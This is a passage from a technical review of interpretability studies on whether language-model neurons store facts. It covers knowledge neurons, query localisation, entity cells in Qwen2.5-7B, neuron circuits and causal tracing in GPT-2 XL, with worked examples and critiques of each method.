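If the procedure specifically detects stored facts, it should do worse on something that isn't a fact. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to grammatical number in BERT, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" had to agree with a noun, as in "those horses". They used the same scoring and again adjusted the filter until it left two to five neurons.

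One neuron passed the filter for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun, and for no pairing with "this" or "that". Another passed for 93% of the pairings with "this" and 75% of the pairings with "that", but for none of the plural ones. The attribution scores were about as concentrated for determiners as for facts, and the neurons for both were mostly in the top layers.

Zeroing the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, as well as "two", "both" and "several", which the search had not used, and it made most singular words more likely. This is good evidence that the neuron has a general function. Zeroing the neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns"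 instead of knowledge.

These interventions rarely changed the model's choice. In the four sets of grammar tests that Niu and colleagues report, accuracy fell by between 2.0 and 5.2 percentage points, with the largest fall from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, they quote another group's tests of knowledge-neuron editing, in which the success rate ranged from 1.66% to 47.86% depending on the model and the dataset, so these edits sometimes work but are unreliable.

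Niu and colleagues' figures also show that the number of neurons found depends heavily on the filter's adjustable setting. For facts about a person's field of work, requiring a neuron to pass on 70% of the phrasings left an average of 0.17 neurons per fact, so at least five in six of these facts had none. The usual handful appeared only when the requirement was lowered to about 52%.

The grammar result means that finding a few high-scoring neurons is not in itself evidence of a stored fact. It does not refute the claim about facts, because a layer could store both facts and grammatical patterns. Niu and colleagues also tested edits made with ROME, which raise separate questions about changing weights. Whether a pattern of word use counts as "knowledge" depends partly on the definition, but the small effect on the model's answers is a problem under any definition.

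### Different phrasings, different neurons

Dai and colleagues assumed that phrasings of the same fact would share the neurons that store it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption on GPT-2 and two larger models, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They found a separate set of knowledge neurons *N_i* for each phrasing, then gave each fact a consistency score:

$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons in more than one } N_i}{\text{number of neurons in any } N_i}$$

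Suppose three phrasings give the sets {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {f, g, h}. Eight neurons appear, and only *a* appears more than once, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125. The measure is lenient because a neuron counts as shared even if it appears for only two of nine phrasings.

Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a cut-off they describe as very low. The share of facts that were inconsistent under all three attribution methods they tried was 77% in LLaMA3-8b, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 42% in GPT-2. With Dai and colleagues' method, the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b averaged 0.03, and even the consistent ones averaged only 0.16.

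Noisy attribution could also produce low overlap, so Chen and colleagues tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of the neurons they had found. The table shows their results for LLaMA3-8b. Higher scores are better in the first three columns of numbers, and a smaller rise in perplexity means less damage to the model's general ability.

| Facts, and neurons erased | Original phrasing | Other phrasings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
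|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, neurons for one phrasing | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for one phrasing | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for any phrasing | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons that score well across phrasings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one phrasing barely affected the model's responses to the others. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing worked better across phrasings but seriously damaged the model's performance elsewhere. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons for these facts are tied to the query rather than the fact, a view they call query localisation.

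The neurons in the last row complicate that conclusion. Chen and colleagues chose them by taking each neuron's average score across phrasings and subtracting a penalty for variation. Erasing them worked nearly as well on other phrasings as on the original and did little damage to unrelated answers. So even an "inconsistent" fact can have some neurons that matter across its phrasings, although a list made from one phrasing hides them. The method resembles Dai and colleagues' filter, and the criticism applies most strongly to studies that use a single prompt. Still, none of the erasures scored above 0.36 on the original phrasing, so zeroing these neurons often failed to remove the fact in any form.

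Chen and colleagues also weakened the model's strongest attention scores. This reduced the activation of a query's own knowledge neurons and made the correct answer less likely, but had little effect on neurons found for other phrasings or on random ones. They infer that attention selects which neurons will supply the answer. If so, a list of neurons is at best a partial explanation of how the model recalls a fact, because it leaves out what activates them.

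### A replication in GPT-2 Small

The most direct challenge comes from Balogh (2026), who studied the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that reads from left to right, in *Darkness Visible*. Using ordinary Wikipedia text, he identified 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons as having general roles. Seven are active on 79% to 91% of tokens, five push the output towards common words such as "the" and "and", ten mostly suppress wrong candidates, and five respond to boundaries between paragraphs or clauses. In a companion paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), he argues that feed-forward layers make something like a yes-or-no decision about whether a token needs further processing.

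Balogh then applied integrated gradients to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of these belonged to the group of 27, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the 27 each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. If neurons held separate facts, the top-ranked neurons should have differed between prompts with the answers "Paris" and "Jupiter". He notes that the comparison with chance is generous, since attribution favours influential neurons and the 27 are influential by definition. The repeated appearance of the same neurons is therefore better evidence than the ratio.

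Zeroing all 20 neurons raised the correct answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose by up to 24.3 points for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. Balogh argues that these neurons push the output towards common function words, so zeroing them lets through an answer that attention has already supplied. In a smaller test, he copied the activations of the 20 neurons between prompts about the capitals of different countries, but none of the five attempts transferred a capital.

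The increase is hard to reconcile with the scoring formula. Removing a single neuron with a high positive score lowers the answer's probability. Removing the 20 neurons could raise that probability only if they interact strongly enough to reverse the effect, or if the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. Balogh does not say whether his ranking ignored the sign. If it did, his 20 neurons are not the kind Dai and colleagues select, because their threshold admits only positive scores.

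The test also used only 20 prompts and one old model. Unlike Dai and colleagues, Balogh describes no filtering across phrasings, and he took 20 neurons per prompt where they kept about four per fact. He leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts or do the same general work. He also looked for facts only in the last layer, the only one where the group's tightly coordinated activity appears. He accepts earlier evidence that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers, so his result doesn't challenge Meng and colleagues' claim about those layers.

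### Influence without storage

Apart from the puzzle about signs, a neuron can score highly for many facts without storing any of them. Imagine a model choosing between only two words, "Dublin" and "the". A neuron that is active whenever a noun should come next lowers the score of "the" from 3 to 1, while "Dublin" stays at 3. The probability of "Dublin" is then

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^1}\approx 0.88$$

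With the neuron at zero, both words score 3 and the probability is 0.50. The neuron therefore gets an attribution score of 0.38 for Ireland's capital, and would get the same score for France's if the other numbers were the same. Its output weights contain nothing about Dublin, Paris or any other city.

Comparing the correct answer with plausible wrong ones would help distinguish the possibilities. Zeroing the neuron in this example would leave the odds of "Dublin" against "Cork" unchanged. A neuron for capital cities would raise the odds of "Dublin" against "Cork" but not against "Paris". Only a neuron carrying the particular fact should raise the odds of "Dublin" against both when the question is about Ireland, and not when it is about France. Dai and colleagues' suppression test measured only the probability of the correct answer, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

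Comparing each neuron with zero is another problem, as it was for the units in *GAN Dissection*. A neuron that is active on nearly every token is rarely at zero, so its score partly reflects the effect of putting the layer in an unusual state. Low scores can also mislead, because neurons that have the same function may all score near zero.

The best evidence for defenders of the knowledge-neuron thesis is that BERT facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average. General-purpose neurons like Balogh's would appear for facts of every kind, so his account probably does not cover most of Dai and colleagues' neurons. The low overlap is weaker evidence that neurons hold individual facts, because neurons that each serve a whole relation would also produce it.

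Defenders can also say that the last layer of GPT-2 is the wrong place to look. *ACE* (2025) likewise concludes that the final layers of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, mainly produce output and do not store most of the knowledge. But Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers, so defenders would have to argue that BERT uses its top layers differently from GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B. That is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

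The modest size of the effects is a weaker objection. If a model holds a fact in several places, removing four neurons should weaken the answer without eliminating it, and a 29% drop is large for removing about one neuron in 9,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that facts the model has learned well may be the consistent ones, so some facts could have stable neurons even if most do not. In GPT-2, erasing the neurons for one phrasing of a consistent fact scored 0.55 on that phrasing and 0.47 on the others. But redundancy also weakens the original claim, because if a model can still recall a fact without its knowledge neurons, the fact must also depend on other parts of the model.

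Others may drop the word "storage" and claim only that the neurons influence the model's answers. Dai and colleagues usually write that the neurons "express" a fact, and neurons that influence an answer are useful to anyone who wants to change it. The evidence fits this weaker claim better, at least for BERT. The thesis that facts are localised to neurons also doesn't have to depend on attribution. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) selects neurons by whether they respond consistently to one named entity, and reports its clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B.

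## Neurons picked out by what they respond to: entity cells and neuron circuits

Attribution starts from the answer, so it can pick out neurons that have little to do with the subject of the question. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, by Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, is the closest language-model counterpart to the image experiments. The researchers first looked for neurons that respond to a particular subject, then intervened on them. The title refers to the grandmother cell, a long-debated idea in neuroscience that a single brain cell might represent one familiar person, such as your grandmother. Yona and colleagues use "entity cell" to mean a neuron that responds to one named person, place or thing and writes a matching representation into the residual stream.

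### Choosing a neuron for an entity

To find the cell for Donald Trump, Yona and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. The prompts keep the entity and vary the attribute, so to be identified as his cell, a neuron has to respond to Trump whichever attribute is mentioned. Dai and colleagues had instead found their knowledge neurons by rewording a single fact.

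Some neurons are always more active than others, so the raw activation *a* is first put on a common scale. The stability score *S* then rewards neurons that respond both strongly and steadily:

$$z = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

Here μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts. A neuron with *z* values of 10 and 12 on two prompts has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. A neuron with values of 2 and 20 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 9 and scores about 13. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate cell.

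The score is noisy because Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, a weakness they acknowledge. A neuron with the unremarkable values 2.00 and 2.02 would score about 404 and beat both neurons in the example. Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, has about 530,000 neurons, so some will give nearly equal values by chance. The formula also doesn't account for how a neuron responds to other entities, so one that responds to every name could rank first for all of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, nearly every entity has its own top neuron.

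Yona and colleagues ran the search on seven models from five families. They used 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and things. These were 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 others, many of them films. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of entities, although the search covered all 28 layers.

One neuron ranked first for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", another for both "FBI" and the bureau's full name, and a third for "Paris" in several scripts, so these neurons respond to more than one string of letters. But some top-ranked neurons don't distinguish between entities. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the search measures activations at the end of the name, so these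 three neurons may respond to the word more than to either entity.

### Suppressing and injecting a cell

In the suppression test, Yona and colleagues multiplied each cell's activation by a factor lowered from 1 to −3. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is the model's normal performance, using its answers about unfamiliar names as the baseline for not knowing the entity. When the factor for Obama's cell (neuron 10,941 in layer 2) reached −3, recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed the test, meaning that suppression greatly reduced recall of the matching entity without breaking the model's output. The cells for some famous entities failed, including those for George Washington, China and Berlin.

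Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 changes it much more than ablation does. If the activation is normally 5, ablation lowers it by 5, to 0, while multiplying by −3 lowers it by 20, to −15. The neuron's output is then reversed and three times as strong as usual, which could cancel what other neurons contribute about Obama. The test therefore shows that the cell's output direction matters for recalling Obama, but a model that fails it could still recall him perfectly well with the cell set to zero. *GAN Dissection* set its units to zero, which tests more directly whether the output depends on them.

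Trump is also a fairly easy control for Obama. Joe Biden or Michelle Obama would be harder controls, since a cell that represented the Obama presidency in general would affect them too.

The injection test asks whether the cell can supply an entity that the prompt doesn't name. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's state at X to the average over many entities. They then changed the activation of one cell:

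$$a \leftarrow m + \alpha(v - m)$$

Here *m* is the cell's value in the average state, *v* is its value when the real name is present, and α is the strength. The cell takes its normal value for the entity at α = 1, and at α = 200, the highest setting, its value is 200 times as far from the average.

An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. There were 262 questions for the 131 cells, and the model answered only 109 of them correctly when it saw the real name. On those 109, injecting the right cell recovered 63.3% of the answers. The average state alone recovered 1.8%, and so did injecting another entity's cell. Using the top five neurons rescued 42 of 79 entities, compared with 41 for a single neuron. The single-neuron result is striking, especially since Balogh copied 20 high-attribution neurons and failed to transfer any of five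 capitals. But Balogh worked in the last layer of a much smaller model.

Two features of the protocol make injection easier. The average state already marks X as an entity, so the cell only has to indicate which one. Yona and colleagues also tried nine strengths for each entity and reported the best, which they say can make the result optimistic. The comparison would be fairer if they used one strength for all entities, or also reported the best of nine for the wrong cells. But the controls scored so low that tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

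The causal effects are much weaker outside the Qwen family. In the table, a cell passes injection if it gave the answer at least 30% of the probability it has when the real name is present, and beat both controls by a set margin. These tests allowed up to five neurons per entity.

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
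| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, only 5 of the 200 entities have a cell that passes both tests. In OLMo-7B, suppressing a cell also reduces recall of the control entity. In these other families, the top neurons tend to be in deeper layers and more spread out. The result holds up better within the Qwen family. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B has the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. The newer Qwen3-8B also has its candidates in early layers, though their causal effects are weaker. Yona and colleagues suggest that training data could explain the difference between families, but they did not test this.

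### The two protocols side by side

| | *GAN Dissection* | *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One channel, of 512 in a layer | One neuron, of about 530,000 in the model |
| Target | A class of object, such as doors | One named entity, such as Barack Obama |
| Selection rule | Overlap with the labelled object, then a search for the 20 units with the largest joint effect | Strong, steady activation on prompts about the entity, then the single top neuron |
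| Intervention | Set to zero, or to a typical value for the object | Multiply by a negative number, or inject at a tuned strength |
| Control | Random units, in the test on visual glitches | Another entity's recall, or another entity's cell |
| Result | Most people disappear from conference rooms, but tables and chairs mostly shrink | 131 of 200 cells pass suppression, and injection recovers 63.3% of 109 known answers |

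The entity-cell result looks stronger in one respect, since one neuron does what took 20 units in the image generator. But the image experiments used gentler interventions and far more test cases. Bau and colleagues measured the loss of trees over 10,000 pictures, while each entity cell was tested with two questions. Two questions about Obama also show little about whether the model has lost everything it knows about him, or whether it now confuses other politicians.

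Objects such as trees also appear in training data more often than most individual entities do. If training produces single neurons for common things, very famous people may have them when obscure people don't. Yona and colleagues report their clearest effects for popular entities, but they did not test obscure ones on the same scale.

### Why access to an entity is not storage of its facts

Suppose Obama's cell writes a vector *e* into the residual stream, and the model can then answer questions about his wife and his birthplace. This could work in two simple ways. In one, *e* is only a label meaning "Obama", and neurons in later layers turn the label into "Michelle" or "Hawaii". In the other, *e* already contains directions for "Michelle" and "Hawaii", and later attention layers pick out the one that answers the question.

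In both cases, suppressing *e* would make the model lose every fact about Obama, and injecting it would restore them. But in the labelling case the cell holds none of those facts. Changing only the name of Obama's wife would then require editing the later layers, because changing the label would affect every other fact about him too.

An experiment could tell the cases apart by leaving the cell on and ablating the feed-forward layers after it. If the model still produced the facts, the cell's output must have contained them. Yona and colleagues did not run this test, but they prefer the labelling account, describing the cells as access points to factual circuits spread over other parts of the model.

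Studies of the timing of recall are consistent with a role for those later circuits. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, intervened on the attention links between tokens. They found that information reaches the position where the model predicts the answer first from the words that express the relation, and later from the subject. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) measured this gap in four model architectures and eight families of prompts, including facts about countries. At the final token, the relation starts to control the output in middle layers, and the entity does so only in late layers. An entity cell in layer 2 is therefore many layers before the point where the entity determines the answer. This fits the labelling account well, though it doesn't prove that the intervening layers supply the fact.

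### An attempt to explain one lookup completely

Two and a half years before the entity-cell paper, *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) examined how neurons in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, look up whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. The team used about 1,500 athletes whose first name and surname are one token each. A name like "Michael Jordan" is a good test because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the sport.

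The Google DeepMind team first simplified the problem. They reported that five feed-forward layers, 2 to 6, could look up an athlete's sport with the rest of the model removed. The input was the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and the output was a linear readout of the sport. This reduced model gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. The team still had to explain how its neurons did this.

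The simplest idea resembles an entity cell. A neuron can detect a full name by computing

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$$

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. Storing athletes efficiently would require each neuron to serve several names, but under this hypothesis each neuron still recognises names directly and then outputs all the facts about them.

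The hypothesis that every neuron recognises names directly failed three tests. In one, cutting the connections between the five layers, particularly those from layer 2, made performance clearly worse, so some layers depend on the results of earlier ones. If the hypothesis were true, all five could work in parallel.

The team also collected nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, ablated each neuron in the five layers separately, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. If the same neurons supplied all the facts, a neuron that mattered for one should have mattered for the others, but the correlations between facts were very low. The only pair with a moderate correlation was the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

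The last test asked where the combination of first name and surname takes place. The researchers measured it with a quantity they call the non-linear excess:

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) - f(\text{Keith Jordan}) - f(\text{Michael Smith}) + f(\text{Keith Smith})$$

This excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for a neuron that detects the full name, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for one that only adds up the evidence from the two names. In neurons that contribute directly to predicting the sport, the neuron's own nonlinearity typically produced only about 23% of the excess. Most of the recognition of the name had already happened in earlier layers.

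The nine-fact test is hard to reconcile with entity cells. If Pythia had a neuron for Michael Jordan in these layers, ablating it should have impaired recall of all nine facts, and the neuron would have stood out when the researchers plotted the effects against each other. But the test covered only one athlete in one model, and ablating neurons individually can miss groups in which some neurons compensate for the loss of another. Repeating the test on Obama's cell in Qwen2.5-7B would show whether the conflicting results come from the models or the methods.

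### A neuron for baseball

The Google DeepMind team did find a neuron that looks like the tree units in image generators. Neuron 6,045 in layer 5 is more active on a random baseball player than on a random athlete from another sport 89.3% of the time. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559, an increase more than three times as large. Much of the damage from zeroing this neuron therefore comes from zero being an unusual value for it.

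The neuron partly amplifies a signal that already represents "baseball". When that part of its input was removed, it still separated baseball players from other athletes about 83% of the time, so it does more than amplify. In Wikipedia text, it also responded to unrelated words, including "External" in "External Links" and the "goal" in "goalkeeping".

Its existence raises a puzzle about how the input can work. Suppose a neuron sees only the sum of the contributions from the first name and the surname. Then

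$$\text{Michael Jordan} + \text{Tim Duncan} = \text{Michael Duncan} + \text{Tim Jordan}$$

because both sides add up the same four names. If the two real basketball players both exceed the neuron's threshold, at least one of the two made-up names must exceed it too. No such neuron can recognise both players without a false alarm. The team therefore proposed that early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, much as a hash function does in computing, and later layers look up the sport from the code.

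The evidence supported only part of this. Most of the layers did go 60% to 70% of the way towards breaking the additive pattern. But the accuracy of a readout of the sport rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. If the early layers only scrambled names, the readout should have been useless until the lookup began. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, so they already contain some information about who exists.

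The team thought it had mostly failed at its main goal of explaining the mechanism. It had narrowed the lookup to five layers and found some meaningful neurons, but it could not say how the remaining neurons produce the right sport. This may be partly because the test had only 1,500 facts from which to explain the behaviour of about 50,000 neurons, so many explanations could fit.

### Circuits made of neurons

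A less demanding approach is to look for a circuit, a group of neurons that accounts for a behaviour, without having to understand each neuron. Most recent circuit studies have used learned features, such as those from sparse autoencoders, instead of neurons, on the assumption that a behaviour involves too many neurons to list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they used the wrong coordinates.

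Those comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward layer, *m*, instead of the neuron activations that produce it. The nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neuron activations would change what the layer computes. The axes of *m* have no such special role, because they could be rotated without changing the computation as long as the rest of the model rotated with them. Using neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

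Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by an attribution score, kept the highest and fixed all the others at their average activations. If *M* is the model's normal preference for the right verb, *C* is its preference with only the circuit active and *A* is its preference with every neuron at its average, then

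$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{C-A}{M-A}$$

For example, if *M* = 4, *C* = 3.6 and *A* = 0, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit at its averages and leaving everything else active. If the circuit is complete, almost none of the preference should remain.

About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons nearly reached the ideal score on both tests, measured on sentences not used to select them. This circuit was no larger than circuits made from learned features. Part of the improvement came from RelP, a newer attribution method that needs one backward pass through the model, where the study's version of integrated gradients used ten. But agreement is a grammatical rule that applies to millions of sentences, and the test sentences followed four simple templates. The result shows that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but not that they can hold an individual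 fact.

A second experiment is closer to factual recall. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model must get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Tracing picked out 257 neurons, each with a description from an automatic system that predicts what activates it. The researchers chose 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

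They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state, as it should if those neurons represent the intermediate step. Scaling each of the other groups also changed the model's top answer, except for the "state" group. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

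These are some of the best examples of individual neurons taking part in factual reasoning, but the neurons' labels are only approximate. According to the automatic descriptions, one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The model seems to reach Austin by combining general-purpose neurons, much as the image classifier recognised ski resorts from snow, mountains, houses and trees. The "Texas" neurons represent the result of getting from Dallas to its state, but the experiment doesn't establish which weights contain that link.

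### Whether the same neurons return

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one prompt also applies to others. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, logic problems and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. They formed a task circuit from the neurons selected in at least half of the examples, then measured what share of each example's selected neurons the circuit included.

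The median coverage was 3.9% with one attribution method and 4.5% with the other. When Li and Subramani used whole feed-forward layers and attention heads instead of neurons, the figures were 88.6% and 78.4%. The neuron lists are much larger than the agreement circuit. Ten per cent of the neurons in these models is about 23,000 to 35,000, so a typical example shared only about 900 to 1,400 of its neurons with the task circuit under the first method.

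The neurons that did recur were specific to their task. Li and Subramani compared how much accuracy a task lost when they zeroed its own circuit with the average it lost when they zeroed each of the other five tasks' circuits. For neurons, the first loss was larger by an average of 29.4 and 26.8 percentage points under the two attribution methods. For whole layers and heads, it was larger by only 0.7 and 5.4 points, because the circuits of different tasks consisted largely of the same feed-forward layers. The same layer can therefore be decisive for almost any task, which weakens claims that a fact is stored in the layer decisive for it.

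If each fact had its own neurons, reuse should be low, because two science questions usually require different facts. Chen and colleagues' test of different phrasings of the same fact is more relevant to whether neurons hold facts. But Li and Subramani also found that, for the same task, only 16% of the neurons picked out by either attribution method were picked out by both. At least some of the variation between neuron lists must therefore come from the methods.

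### Neuron groups found without choosing a task

All these studies began with a behaviour that a person had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead used ordinary text to find groups of neurons. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer at the final token. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, then used a graph-clustering algorithm to divide them into communities of up to 128 neurons.

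They tested the communities on another ten million prompts. A community counted as explaining a prompt if it met three conditions within some set of layers. First, removing the community changed the model's predictions substantially. Second, removing all the neurons in those layers also changed them substantially. Third, keeping only the community, plus a few neurons that are nearly always active, left the predictions almost unchanged. The second condition excludes layers that do nothing important for the prompt, where keeping any handful of neurons would seem to be enough.

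The method found a community that explained at least one layer for 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. When the same community had to explain at least 12 layers, the figure fell to 3.3%. These explanations cover only part of the model's computation.

One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers, except four that are nearly always active, gave 0.053.

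Yet removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect. With the rest of those layers switched off, the average divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07. The most influential neuron, in layer 14, produced most of the group's effect on its own, but the others could make up for its absence. This redundancy is a reason to be cautious about the one-at-a-time ablations in *Fact Finding*. But in another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

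Few of the communities appear to retrieve facts. A language model classified 42.3% of them as mainly completing common phrases such as "make up", 19.5% as suppressing particular words, and 3.7% as retrieval and computation, a category that also includes arithmetic. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be inaccurate.

The method is also poorly suited to finding facts. It covers only the final token, whereas entity cells act at the end of a name, which usually comes earlier in the prompt. It also includes only pairs of neurons that appear together on at least five prompts, and many facts come up too rarely for that. Shilov and colleagues speculate that models reserve small groups of neurons for computations that are frequent and need a precise answer, such as closing a bracket. Most individual facts need a precise answer but come up rarely, so if they are right, facts would be among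 the things least likely to have their own neurons.

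## Restoring activations layer by layer

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as ROME, treats the model's computation as a grid of token positions and layers. It tests the whole state at each point instead of starting with chosen neurons. The method became widely used, and *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) describes it as a central framework for interpreting models and editing their knowledge.

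### Three runs of one prompt

The experimenter runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the tokens that name the Space Needle. This removes much of the information about what the sentence describes, so "Seattle" becomes less likely. The third run, corrupted with restoration, repeats the corrupted run, but the experimenter puts back the saved clean state at a single token and layer and lets the model compute the rest. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, the restored state carried information that can produce the answer.

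Two differences in the probability of the correct object *o* summarise the result:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.50. If restoring the layer-15 state at "Needle" raises the probability to 0.35, that state has an indirect effect of 0.25. If restoring the layer-15 state at "is" raises it only to 0.12, that state has an indirect effect of 0.02. Indirect effects are not shares of the total effect, because they can add up to more than it. The states at "Needle" in layers 14, 15 and 16 contain much the same information, so each might have an indirect effect of 0.25, which would make their sum 0.75.

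Like insertion in an image generator, restoration tests whether a state is sufficient, not whether it is necessary.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completed correctly. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's input vectors, and they repeated each trace with ten noise samples. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from about 27% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

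Restoring a single state had a large effect in two parts of the grid. One was at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from there. The other was at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect at layer 15 was 8.7 points, nearly half the total effect. A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so the last token of a name is the first whose state can depend on the whole name.

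Restoring only what the feed-forward layers had added at the last subject token had an effect that peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for the attention layers. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

Individual facts differ in ways these averages don't show. The decisive token was "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player". When Meng and colleagues restored the best group of feed-forward outputs for each fact, the average probability rose to 23.6%. It rose to only 15.0% when they restored the single location that worked best across all the facts. Some of this gap comes from picking the highest of many measurements, but the examples suggest that the best location does vary.

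The same two sites appeared in smaller versions of GPT-2 and in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers had a more visible role in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers four models in a test of newer designs. Masked diffusion models fill in blanked-out words instead of writing strictly from left to right. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the feed-forward layers, and a late site at the answer, mainly in attention. The peak was lower in the diffusion models, even for facts the models predicted with similar confidence, so their recall may be more spread out.

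### Cutting the feed-forward path

A restored state contains everything the model has computed at that token so far, and later layers continue to process it. A large effect from restoring layer 5 could therefore depend on computation in layer 10. Meng and colleagues tested for this by repeating the restorations with the feed-forward outputs at that token frozen at their corrupted values.

Suppose restoring the layer-5 state normally raises the probability of "Seattle" from 0.10 to 0.30, but only to 0.12 when the feed-forward outputs are frozen. Most of this effect then comes through later feed-forward layers. If restoring the layer-25 state raises the probability to about 0.30 with or without freezing, the feed-forward computation needed for this effect is complete by layer 25.

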